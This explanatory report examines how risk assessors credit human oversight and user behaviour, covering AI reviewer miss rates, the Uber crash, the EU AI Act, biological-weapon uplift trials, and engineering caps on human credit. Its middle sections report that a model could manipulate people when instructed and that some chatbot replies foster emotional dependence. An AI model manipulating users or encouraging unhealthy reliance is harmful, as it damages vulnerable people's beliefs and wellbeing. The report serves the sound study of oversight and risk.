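A reviewer's miss rate can rise when an AI system improves, even if the reviewer stays as attentive. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors a year, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. The reviewer misses 2% of the obvious errors and 42% of the subtle ones, so 10 errors get through and the overall miss rate is 10%. A new version of the agent makes only the 20 subtle errors. The reviewer still misses 8.4 of them, so the overall miss rate rises to 42%. The agent makes 80% fewer errors, but only 16% fewer get past the reviewer.

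If the reviewer also starts to skim because errors are rare, and misses 60% of the subtle ones, 12 errors a year get through, which is more than before the upgrade. An assessor using the old miss rate of 10% would predict only two.

Reviewers who already miss 86% of errors can't get much worse, so a better agent will almost certainly reduce the total that gets through, but reviewers who miss 1% could become many times worse. The credit given to the most reliable reviewers therefore most needs rechecking after an upgrade. Rechecking also becomes harder as the agent improves, because real errors become too rare to give a reliable miss rate.

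### The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the automation failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation report, describes how that safeguard failed.

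The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down towards it for nearly a third of the trip. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergencies like this to the operator, who looked up only about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

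The NTSB attributes the distraction to automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. Over 73 uneventful trips, the operator repeatedly saw the car manage without help, though those trips may also have looked like a good safety record.

Uber had made itself more dependent on this one person. About five months earlier, it had removed the second operator from its test cars and given the remaining one both jobs. It also deactivated Volvo's collision warnings and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

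Uber also had cameras pointed at the operators and a rule against using phones, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, so it may have missed many more. The violations were a warning, before the crash, that operators did not always watch the road. An assessor who credited the rule and the cameras would have credited measures that the company hardly enforced.

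When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the new monitoring began to address the failures of oversight. Uber also kept Volvo's braking system switched on, and that system still works when a person is distracted.

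### Ways to improve review

Having people make their own decision before they see the AI's is a promising approach. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance on AI advice. In the server example, the engineer could read the original request and list the machines that should change before seeing the agent's proposal. The engineer would then notice a mismatch more easily.

Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but they can also make people trust wrong answers more. If a prompt lists the files a command will delete, the user can check the list, but a paragraph from the agent arguing that the command is safe may only persuade them.

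A better display can speed up human review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Such an interface may still be worth having because it saves time, but it would not justify giving the review more credit as a mitigation.

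A company can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting harmless ones in the work they normally review. If an engineer misses 10 out of 100 planted errors, their true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 5% and 18%. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, because they would see errors more often. But the measured rate would be misleading if the planted errors were easier to recognise than real ones, or if reviewers knew when they were being tested.

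### What European law expects of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, as amended to July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for problems, interpret its output, and override that output or stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much.

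These requirements cover much of what a reviewer needs, but the article does not specify a minimum catch rate or how much time a reviewer should have. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the article places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on providers, although the organisations that use the systems control many of its causes, such as workload. Those organisations have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

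Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will address awareness of automation bias merely by putting a notice in the instructions, and argue that the law should require measures that make the bias less likely. They also warn of the opposite error, in which reviewers learn to distrust the system and overrule correct outputs. Enforcement will be difficult because a single bad decision does not prove that the reviewer was biased, and many decisions have no agreed right answer.

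For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A written requirement may not ensure that the checks are separate, since the Sydney hospital also had a policy that called for independent checks. A regulator would have to observe how the two people work to know whether they comply.

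Most of these duties are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The technical standards that should explain how to comply are also late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality across their organisations.

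## Risks that pass through the behaviour of users and attackers

Many harms from AI models happen only because of what the people using them do. A company has much less control over these people than over its reviewers, whom it can test by planting errors in their work and give more time if they miss too many. An assessor who rates such risks is partly predicting how strangers will behave, including whether an attacker will want a weapon, try to make one and succeed, or whether a lonely person will keep returning to a chatbot instead of seeing friends.

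### From intent to attack

Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI breaks the prediction into steps in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The analysis covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti estimates how many people there are of each type, what share could make a virus, what share of those could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, and what share would try in a given year. Where a table cell has two figures, the second assumes help from a future AI system that coaches people in laboratory work and planning.

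| Group | People | Could make the virus | Could manage the rest | Would try in a year | Expected attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 per million | 0.006 → 0.012 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 33% | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.002 → 0.044 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 33% | 0.01 → 0.02 per million | 0.0007 → 0.013 |

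Righetti gives each attempt a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. Multiplying the rounded figures gives an annual probability of about 0.17% without AI help and 1.4% with it, close to the 0.15% and 1.0% from Righetti's simulations.

In this model, AI help changes which group accounts for most of the expected attempts, as well as how many to expect. Biologists with PhDs account for about 70% of expected attempts without AI help, while graduates account for about 63% with it. Expected attempts by graduates rise 22-fold. A factor of 11 comes from greater ability, which a trial could in principle measure. The other factor of 2 comes from an assumption that more of the capable graduates would try, which no trial can test. Historical records are of little use for checking this assumption either, since 0.002 attempts a year is one every 500 years.

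Righetti's estimates are correspondingly uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it is not an independent check because they had already seen Righetti's reasoning.

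### Trials of planning

Researchers measure the effect of AI with uplift trials, which usually compare people who have AI help with people who have only the internet. In February 2026, Anthropic raised three doubts about its own tests that also apply to these trials: who the attackers would be, how much hands-on skill matters, and how well proxy tasks represent the dangerous ones.

Writing a plan is the most common proxy. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the early trials. One trial, with 9 to 12 students, had no comparison group. RAND, a research organisation, scored attack plans from 45 people, and OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biological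 attacks. They also recommended studying the whole chain of steps, because getting information is only an early one.

Anthropic later found a larger effect with a newer model. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, 2.53 times the 25% scored by people with only the internet. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was a ratio of 2.8. The company reported an uncertainty of 13 percentage points around the 63%, so the true ratio could be on either side of the threshold.

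The ratio compares marks and does not measure the chance of success. Every participant made critical errors, and a plan with a fatal error fails whether it earns 63% of the marks or 25%. But a real attacker might have months to find and correct the error. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6 because it reserves these expensive trials for models that might qualify for weaker safeguards.

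*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger planning trial at Amazon. The 527 participants, who had limited education in the relevant science, each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group used a pre-release AI model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

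Amazon called an improvement "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. The company then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Such a strict rule prevents false alarms, but a finding of no material uplift does not rule out a smaller uplift. Each group had only about 45 people per type of weapon, so a modest benefit could easily have failed to reach significance. The experts also had to guess whether a plan would work, since nobody could ethically carry one out.

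AI has helped novices more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which people with and without AI did about equally well.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A model's good answers may not help someone who can't do the laboratory work. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a working laboratory that tested whether such knowledge helps novices in practice.

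Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Seventy-six participants had only the internet. The other 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

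| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. The core result is based on only nine successes, five without AI and four with it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they saw, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

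After the trial, the researchers combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. An assessor who reported "no significant difference" as "no uplift" would ignore most of that range. Participants with AI also got further on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

The study offers some evidence that a lack of hands-on skill is a real barrier. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. But more than half of the participants without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

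Bad advice from the models was another obstacle. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed participants' conversations and found that the models had often been wrong, for example about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Some of the apparent protection from inexperience therefore came from model faults that developers have since reduced. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Neither shows that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed, which would take another laboratory trial.

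The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing. But they had to stop after eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk.

Even with a precise laboratory result, an assessor would still have to estimate how it changes the risk of an attack. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. In Righetti's scenario, graduates become 11 times as likely to be able to make a virus, and the total risk rises about sevenfold. The two estimates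 cover different events, but they show how much the change in risk depends on the other steps leading to an attack.

### Average participants and rare attackers

Trials measure an average across all participants, while the risk may come almost entirely from a few unusual people. Suppose 1 person in 100 has the patience and talent to make a weapon, and AI raises that person's chance of success from 10% to 60%. Everyone else fails with or without AI. The average success rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, far too small a change for a trial of 150 people to detect. With 77 people in the AI group, there is a 46% chance that it contains no such person.

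Averages of experts' ratings have the same weakness. In the Amazon trial, experts put the average chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties as low as 2.6%. They could have reached that average by giving every plan a 2.6% chance, or by rating one plan in 38 certain to work and the rest certain to fail. The second case would be much more worrying if the best planners were also the most likely to act.

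Persistence probably matters a great deal. Righetti cites forecasters who estimated that a graduate without AI help would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort and a 7% chance after a year. Allowing for how many people would keep going, 85% of the expected successes came from those who spent at least six months. A trial that lasts two days or eight weeks is too short to capture these successes.

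Success at one step is also evidence that a person will succeed at the next. People who complete the laboratory work may be unusually capable or determined, so they are more likely than the average person to manage the rest of the plan. An assessor who multiplies the general population's average success rates for the two steps will underestimate the risk from this group, for the same reason that multiplying the miss rates of two similar monitors understates how often both fail.

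Novices may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The biological misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 all involved scientists. Amazon excluded people with that much expertise from its trial in order to study a defined group of non-experts, so its results provide little evidence about scientists.

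Real attackers can also be less competent than volunteers. Righetti notes that many lone attackers make operational mistakes, and one study found that 76% of them leaked something about their intentions. An assessor who imagines only brilliant, patient attackers will overestimate the average threat, though one such attacker could account for most of the harm.

### When attackers change route

Attackers can respond to a safeguard by avoiding it. Suppose an attacker can choose between three AI models, with a 10% chance of success using model A, 8% using model B and 3% using model C. Strong safeguards would reduce the chance to 1% for any model that has them.

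| Models with safeguards | Best chance left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A | 8% |
| A and B | 3% |
| A, B and C | 1% |

The developer of model A has made it ten times safer, but an attacker who knows the alternatives is only 20% less likely to succeed.

Some of the alternatives are models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across many kinds of harm. But someone who downloads a model runs it on their own computers, where the developer can't block an answer, ban the user or fix a bypass.

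Attackers who switch routes also have to learn that a better one exists, may get worse help from it, and spend longer on a project that somebody might notice, so some will give up. In this example, the true credit for A's safeguards therefore lies between a fifth and nine-tenths of the risk, and it changes whenever another company releases a model.

### Measuring manipulation

Ordinary users rarely intend harm, so researchers can study them directly. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this with about 10,000 participants in the United States, Britain and India, who talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour.

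The model could manipulate people when told to, but its success varied by subject and country. Using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make it more successful. This makes assessment harder, because software can easily count manipulative messages, but measuring their effects takes thousands of volunteers. A result for British users discussing investments may also not hold for Indian users discussing their health. Experiments can involve only small stakes, so researchers have to infer what would happen if someone's life savings were at risk.

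OpenAI has changed its mind about whether to rate this kind of risk. Persuasion was one of the four areas in its 2023 framework, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o as a borderline medium risk because of its persuasive writing. The April 2025 framework dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address in other ways, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning. The removal did not mean that OpenAI had found its models to be less persuasive, but anyone who compared only the ratings would see a medium risk disappear.

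### Emotional reliance

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial of how chatbot use affects wellbeing. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less.

The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but not the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell how participants would have fared without one. The effects also differed between people and types of conversation, so no single figure describes them all.

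A companion analysis of real use found that emotional conversations were concentrated among a small share of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. These people would barely affect an average over all users, just as a rare attacker barely affects an average over novices.

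Reliance also builds up gradually, so it is hard to detect by testing one answer at a time. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies encourage a user to depend on it. Someone who receives 20 replies a day will see about 20 of these in 100 days. They might have no effect on a person with close friends but a large effect on someone who has just lost a partner. A four-week study may be too short to detect this, and a developer may replace the model before a longer study is finished.

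Assessors then have to decide how serious the harm is. The American military's scale refers to lost working days and deaths, but there is no agreed equivalent for growing lonelier or trusting a chatbot more than a spouse. Using the Australian matrix, one assessor might treat mild loneliness as a minor but almost certain harm and rate the risk medium. Another might consider suicide, treat it as severe but unlikely, and rate the same chatbot's risk high. Even psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when OpenAI asked them to judge whether its models' replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable.

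### Why rate these risks at all

One objection to rating such risks is that a rating makes guesswork look like measurement. The objection has some merit, since the top of Righetti's range for the risk with AI help is nearly 100 times the bottom. A single word such as "low" would hide that spread, and a developer might choose the word that suits its plans.

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even if nobody has rated the risk. If an assessment leaves out manipulation because the evidence is poor, the people deciding may in effect treat that risk as zero. They may also spend money on the risks that are easiest to measure instead of those that could do the most harm.

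Critics can also dispute a rating more easily when they can see the reasoning behind it, as with Anthropic's figures for novel weapons. Someone who thinks Righetti's estimates of intent are ten times too high can lower them and see that the risk falls tenfold. For emotional reliance, a developer could publish which users it worried about, how long it followed them and what it counted as serious harm. A reader who disagreed with any of these choices could then work out whether the rating would change.

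## Engineering rules that limit credit for human action

Engineers in older industries also struggle to predict how people will run their plants, drive their cars and use their medical devices. Many manage without a precise number for human behaviour because their rules limit how much credit an assessor may give for human action. Some rules cap this credit, and others allow none.

### Design first, warnings last

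ISO 12100, the international machinery standard, follows the same order of preference as ISO/IEC's general guidance: safer design first, then guards, then warnings. If a machine could crush a finger, the designer might narrow the gap until no finger fits. If that is impossible, the designer fits a guard and uses a warning sign only for any remaining danger.

MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard for system safety, has five steps, from the most effective to the least:

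1. Choose a design or material that eliminates the hazard.
2. Change the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as ones that interrupt the events leading to a mishap.
4. Add devices that warn people of the danger.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Programmes should avoid relying on the fifth step alone for a hazard that could kill or permanently disable someone. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide to American defence purchasing, is stricter and requires a specific waiver before a written warning can be the only protection against such a hazard. It lists human error and staff turnover as weaknesses of procedures and training.

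An assessor can apply this order without knowing how often people obey warnings. If a company can withhold an AI agent's permission to delete the customer database, it doesn't have to estimate how often an engineer would catch a bad deletion. But the order ranks only types of measure, so a poorly made guard may protect people less than good training does. The order also doesn't measure the remaining risk, so somebody still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

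### Information for users of medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses a similar order but distinguishes two kinds of information. Information for safety is instruction on how to avoid a harm, such as "do not use this pump near an MRI scanner". Disclosure of residual risk describes the danger that remains, so that a doctor and patient can decide whether to use the device. Manufacturers can count information for safety as a mitigation, but they must verify that it works, for instance by watching typical users follow the instructions.

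European rules have been stricter. In the 2012 European edition of the standard, an annex on its differences from EU law barred manufacturers from claiming any further risk reduction for information they gave to users. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, instead lists safety information and training as the last way to control a risk, after safe design and protective measures. It sets no figure for how much they may reduce the risk.

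Refusing all credit for warnings is crude, because some prevent accidents. But it stops a manufacturer from reporting a smaller risk for an unchanged device by adding a sentence to the manual. A chatbot developer would get no credit under the 2012 rule for a notice that the model can make mistakes. To get credit under ISO 14971, the developer would need evidence that people who read the notice check the answers more carefully.

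### The limit of one failure in ten

In process plants, assessors can usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, equivalent to a probability of failure on demand of about 0.1. The limit comes from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, which caps the credit for a plant's ordinary controls. British guidance counts operators' actions as part of those controls, as *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains. Chambers reviewed claims about operators' responses for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

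A more detailed calculation does not remove the limit. Analysts at one fuel depot calculated a failure probability of 0.079 for a tank gauge, its alarms and a supervisor's response. Chambers and colleagues replied that the depot could not claim a probability below 0.1, because the gauge's development had not met the standard required of a safety system.

According to Chambers, HSE does not give operators even this much credit if they depend on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or have to use a valve that another safeguard also uses. It also gives no credit if other work competes for their time.

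The alarm guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, lets a plant claim a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.01 for an operator's response only if the alarm system is built to safety standards and separate from the ordinary controls. The alarm must also be very obvious, the response must be simple and always the same, and the plant must train operators for that fault and audit their performance. The guide advises against claiming better than 0.01 for any operator action. An engineer who reviews an AI agent's proposals would not qualify for this extra credit, because every proposal is different and may need a different response.

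### Floors in British nuclear analysis

Nuclear analysts often have to combine several human errors, and multiplying their probabilities can give an implausibly small result. British analysts guard against this by setting floors for the combined probability, called human performance limiting values. Commonly cited floors are about 1 in 10,000 for one operator and 1 in 100,000 for a team.

Suppose an accident happens only if four people all miss the same fault, and each misses it 1 time in 100. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1 in 100 million. An analyst applying the team's floor would instead use 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times higher. The floor allows for causes the analyst has not thought of, such as an incorrect drawing that misleads all four people.

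British designers have also restricted credit for quick action by operators. At Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk, they followed a 30-minute rule, which required automatic systems to keep the plant safe for the first half-hour after a fault without help from the operators. Operators could act sooner, but the safety case did not depend on it.

### Controllability in cars

Car makers can get substantial credit for human action. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers consider how severe the harm from a malfunction could be, how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how able the driver or other people involved are to avoid the harm, which the standard calls controllability. Together these factors determine how rigorously the company must develop the system, from level A to level D, the most demanding.

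The table shows the effect for a malfunction that could kill someone in a common driving situation.

| People who could avoid the harm | Controllability class | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% | C1 | B |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | C |
| Less than 90% | C3 | D |

A car maker can therefore build the same system less rigorously if it shows that most drivers could cope with a malfunction. The usual guidance on how to show this is ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), which came out of three European research projects that ran from 1998 to 2008, according to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). The ACEA code allows a company to test the system on ordinary drivers, or to have a panel of experts or the development team approve it.

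In the common version of the test, 20 drivers who do not expect the malfunction each experience it once, and the system passes if all 20 avoid a crash. Suppose a share *p* of all drivers could do so. If the company picks drivers at random, the chance that all 20 succeed is *p*²⁰. When *p* is 0.86,

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

If only 86% of drivers could avoid the crash, every driver in the test would avoid it about 1 time in 20, and less often if the true share were lower. If every driver does avoid it, the company can say with 95% confidence that at least 86% of drivers could.

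This is slightly less than the 90% in the definition of C2, although the code accepts it. Weitzel (2013), in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions*, gives a formula for the number of drivers needed if none of them fails:

*n* = log(1 − confidence) / log(required success rate)

At 95% confidence, a company must test 29 drivers to show a success rate of at least 90%, and 299 to show at least 99%. If any driver fails, it must test more.

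The next table gives the chance that a system passes, depending on how many drivers could really control it.

| True success rate | 20 out of 20 succeed | 29 out of 29 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 12% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% |

The test is good at rejecting bad systems, but it also rejects some very good ones. A company whose system fails may be tempted to change a detail and try again. If it tested five designs, each of which only 86% of drivers could control, it would have about a 22% chance of at least one perfect score. An assessor should therefore ask how many tests came before the successful one.

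C1, the class that earns the most credit, often has the least experimental support. Weitzel reports that the code describes a statistical proof of C1 as too much work, and that companies commonly use expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2.

Even a good result applies only to the situation tested. The standard assumes a driver in good condition, but someone supervising an automated system may have stopped paying attention, as the operator in the Uber crash had.

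Drivers can also misunderstand what the car is doing. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who thinks cruise control is slowing the car for traffic when the car is only losing speed on a hill. The paper finds that no single method fully measures this kind of confusion.

Telling drivers about a system may not be enough either. In an experiment on false automatic braking, 25 of 32 drivers could not override it by pressing the accelerator, although half of the 32 had received the kind of information found in a car's manual.

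### How fuel depots credited their staff

The 15 fuel depot studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed for HSE show how assessors can respect a ceiling on each safeguard and still give people far too much credit. Several assessors divided the events that could start an overfill into separate human errors and multiplied the probabilities. One depot received four ships a year and considered what would happen if a ship carried too much fuel:

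| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Ships per year | 4 |
| The ship has more fuel than its documents state | 0.01 |
| An outside inspector misses the excess | 0.001 |
| The operator monitoring the transfer misses it | 0.75 |
| A second operator, at the tank, misses it | 0.001 |
| The excess goes into the tank under study | 1/9 |

Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of one overfill in about 300 million years. Both operators relied on the same gauge, so a fault in it could mislead them both. If the assessor had applied the nuclear floor of 1 in 100,000 to the four human errors together, the estimate would have been one overfill in about 225,000 years, more than 1,000 times as frequent.

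The same depot also credited one operator twice. It had two alarms, and for each it assumed a 10% chance that the equipment would fail and a 10% chance that the operator would not respond. Each safeguard then fails 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time, and if they are independent, both fail 3.6% of the time. But the same operator had to respond to both alarms. If an operator who misses one alarm always misses the other, both safeguards fail

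0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.9%

of the time, three times as often. Eleven of the 15 depots relied on two alarms that each needed a human response.

Another depot gave its staff no credit for monitoring a transfer, because they had also set it up, but credited the same staff with a tenfold reduction for answering alarms. A third claimed that an overflow would go undetected only 1.9% of the time. An operator walked round the site every two hours, which left a 75% chance of missing a leak in its first half-hour, and the rest of the credit came from detectors that the depot might install later.

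Estimates of how often something would start an overfill ranged from once in about 4,300 years to nearly 12 times a year. The depot with the highest estimate made 192 transfers a year and the one with the lowest made 14, but that explains only a small part of the 50,000-fold difference. Their studies also used very different error probabilities for similar work. The low estimate used 0.001, from a published table, for an operator checking the space left in a tank, while the high estimate used HEART to get 0.048 for miscalculating that space. The reviewers thought the HEART figure reasonable, although they suspected that the study as a whole was too cautious.

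Copied figures can be roughly right. One depot used its own records and found 0.76 wrong valve selections a year in 960 transfers, or about 1 in 1,300, which is close to the 1 in 1,000 that others had copied for connecting the wrong tank. However, the depots that copied the figure had no way of knowing this, and the records include only mistakes that somebody noticed and wrote down.

Only one of the 15 studies checked how its result would change if an input changed. Even so, 11 recommended a new or better safety system, typically one that closes the valve automatically. At the depot with the 300-million-year estimate, the calculated requirement was a system at the lowest reliability level, but the consultant recommended the next level up, and the reviewers agreed because the data were so uncertain. The preference for automatic protection partly made up for the poor treatment of human error.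 Chambers notes that after the Buncefield explosion, tank filling relied on an electromechanical last line of protection as well as on operators.

### The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from this sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and two crews lost control in crashes that killed 346 people.

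Aviation rules allow less severe failures to happen more often. A "major" failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one must be rarer than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem. That assumption made the permitted failure rate 10,000 times higher than under a catastrophic rating, and made it easier to justify relying on one sensor.

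Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the aircraft's nose. A real sensor fault also set off several warnings, including a shaking control column, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The fault that created the danger therefore also made the pilots less reliable as a safeguard. Even if many more pilots had responded correctly in the simulator, the results could not have justified the rating, because the tests left out those warnings.

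Boeing also had evidence that some pilots would respond too slowly. It had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a congressional investigation reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. One slow response does not show how often pilots would fail, but it was a good reason to test more pilots before relying on the assumption.

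### Whether ceilings undervalue skilled people

Critics of ceilings can point out that the day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane and landed safely. People can deal with situations that designers did not foresee, and an organisation that gets no credit for exceptional staff has less reason to train them. It may also replace them with automation that fails in new ways.

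A limit on credit can also make a calculation wrong. Suppose the company with the AI agent measured its first engineer's miss rate at 1 in 100. Under a limit of 1 in 10, an assessor would overstate the risk tenfold, and the company might pay for another safeguard it doesn't need.

EEMUA's conditions partly answer this objection, because a plant can claim more credit if it has better equipment and audits its operators. An organisation also benefits from having fewer accidents, regardless of what its assessor records. It may not need a better number, since Chambers warns that focusing on numerical estimates of human reliability can distract engineers from finding barriers against the errors.

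A ceiling can also allow too much credit if assessors treat it as the normal value, as happened at many of the fuel depots. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, paid testers missed 86% of them. An assessor who assumed that testers would miss 10% would have underestimated the number getting through by a factor of more than eight.

### Which rules suit AI oversight

Ziosi and colleagues find that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management. The order of preference is probably the easiest rule to adopt, and the EU's AI Act already requires it for high-risk systems. Providers must first reduce risks through design, then add controls, and then provide information and training. This order works well for an agent, because a company can remove permissions the agent doesn't need. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because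 removing everything the model knows about dangerous chemistry would also make it less useful to chemists.

A shared ceiling would help where several people review the same work. In the server example, the two engineers together reduce the risk a hundredfold, and the company expects 0.001 damaging events a year. If an assessor allowed only a tenfold reduction for all human review, the calculation would be

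10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01

and the rating would rise from low to medium. The company could earn a low rating again by adding an automatic test that independently blocks nine in ten damaging changes. A third reviewer would make no difference to the rating, which is reasonable if all three would read the same description.

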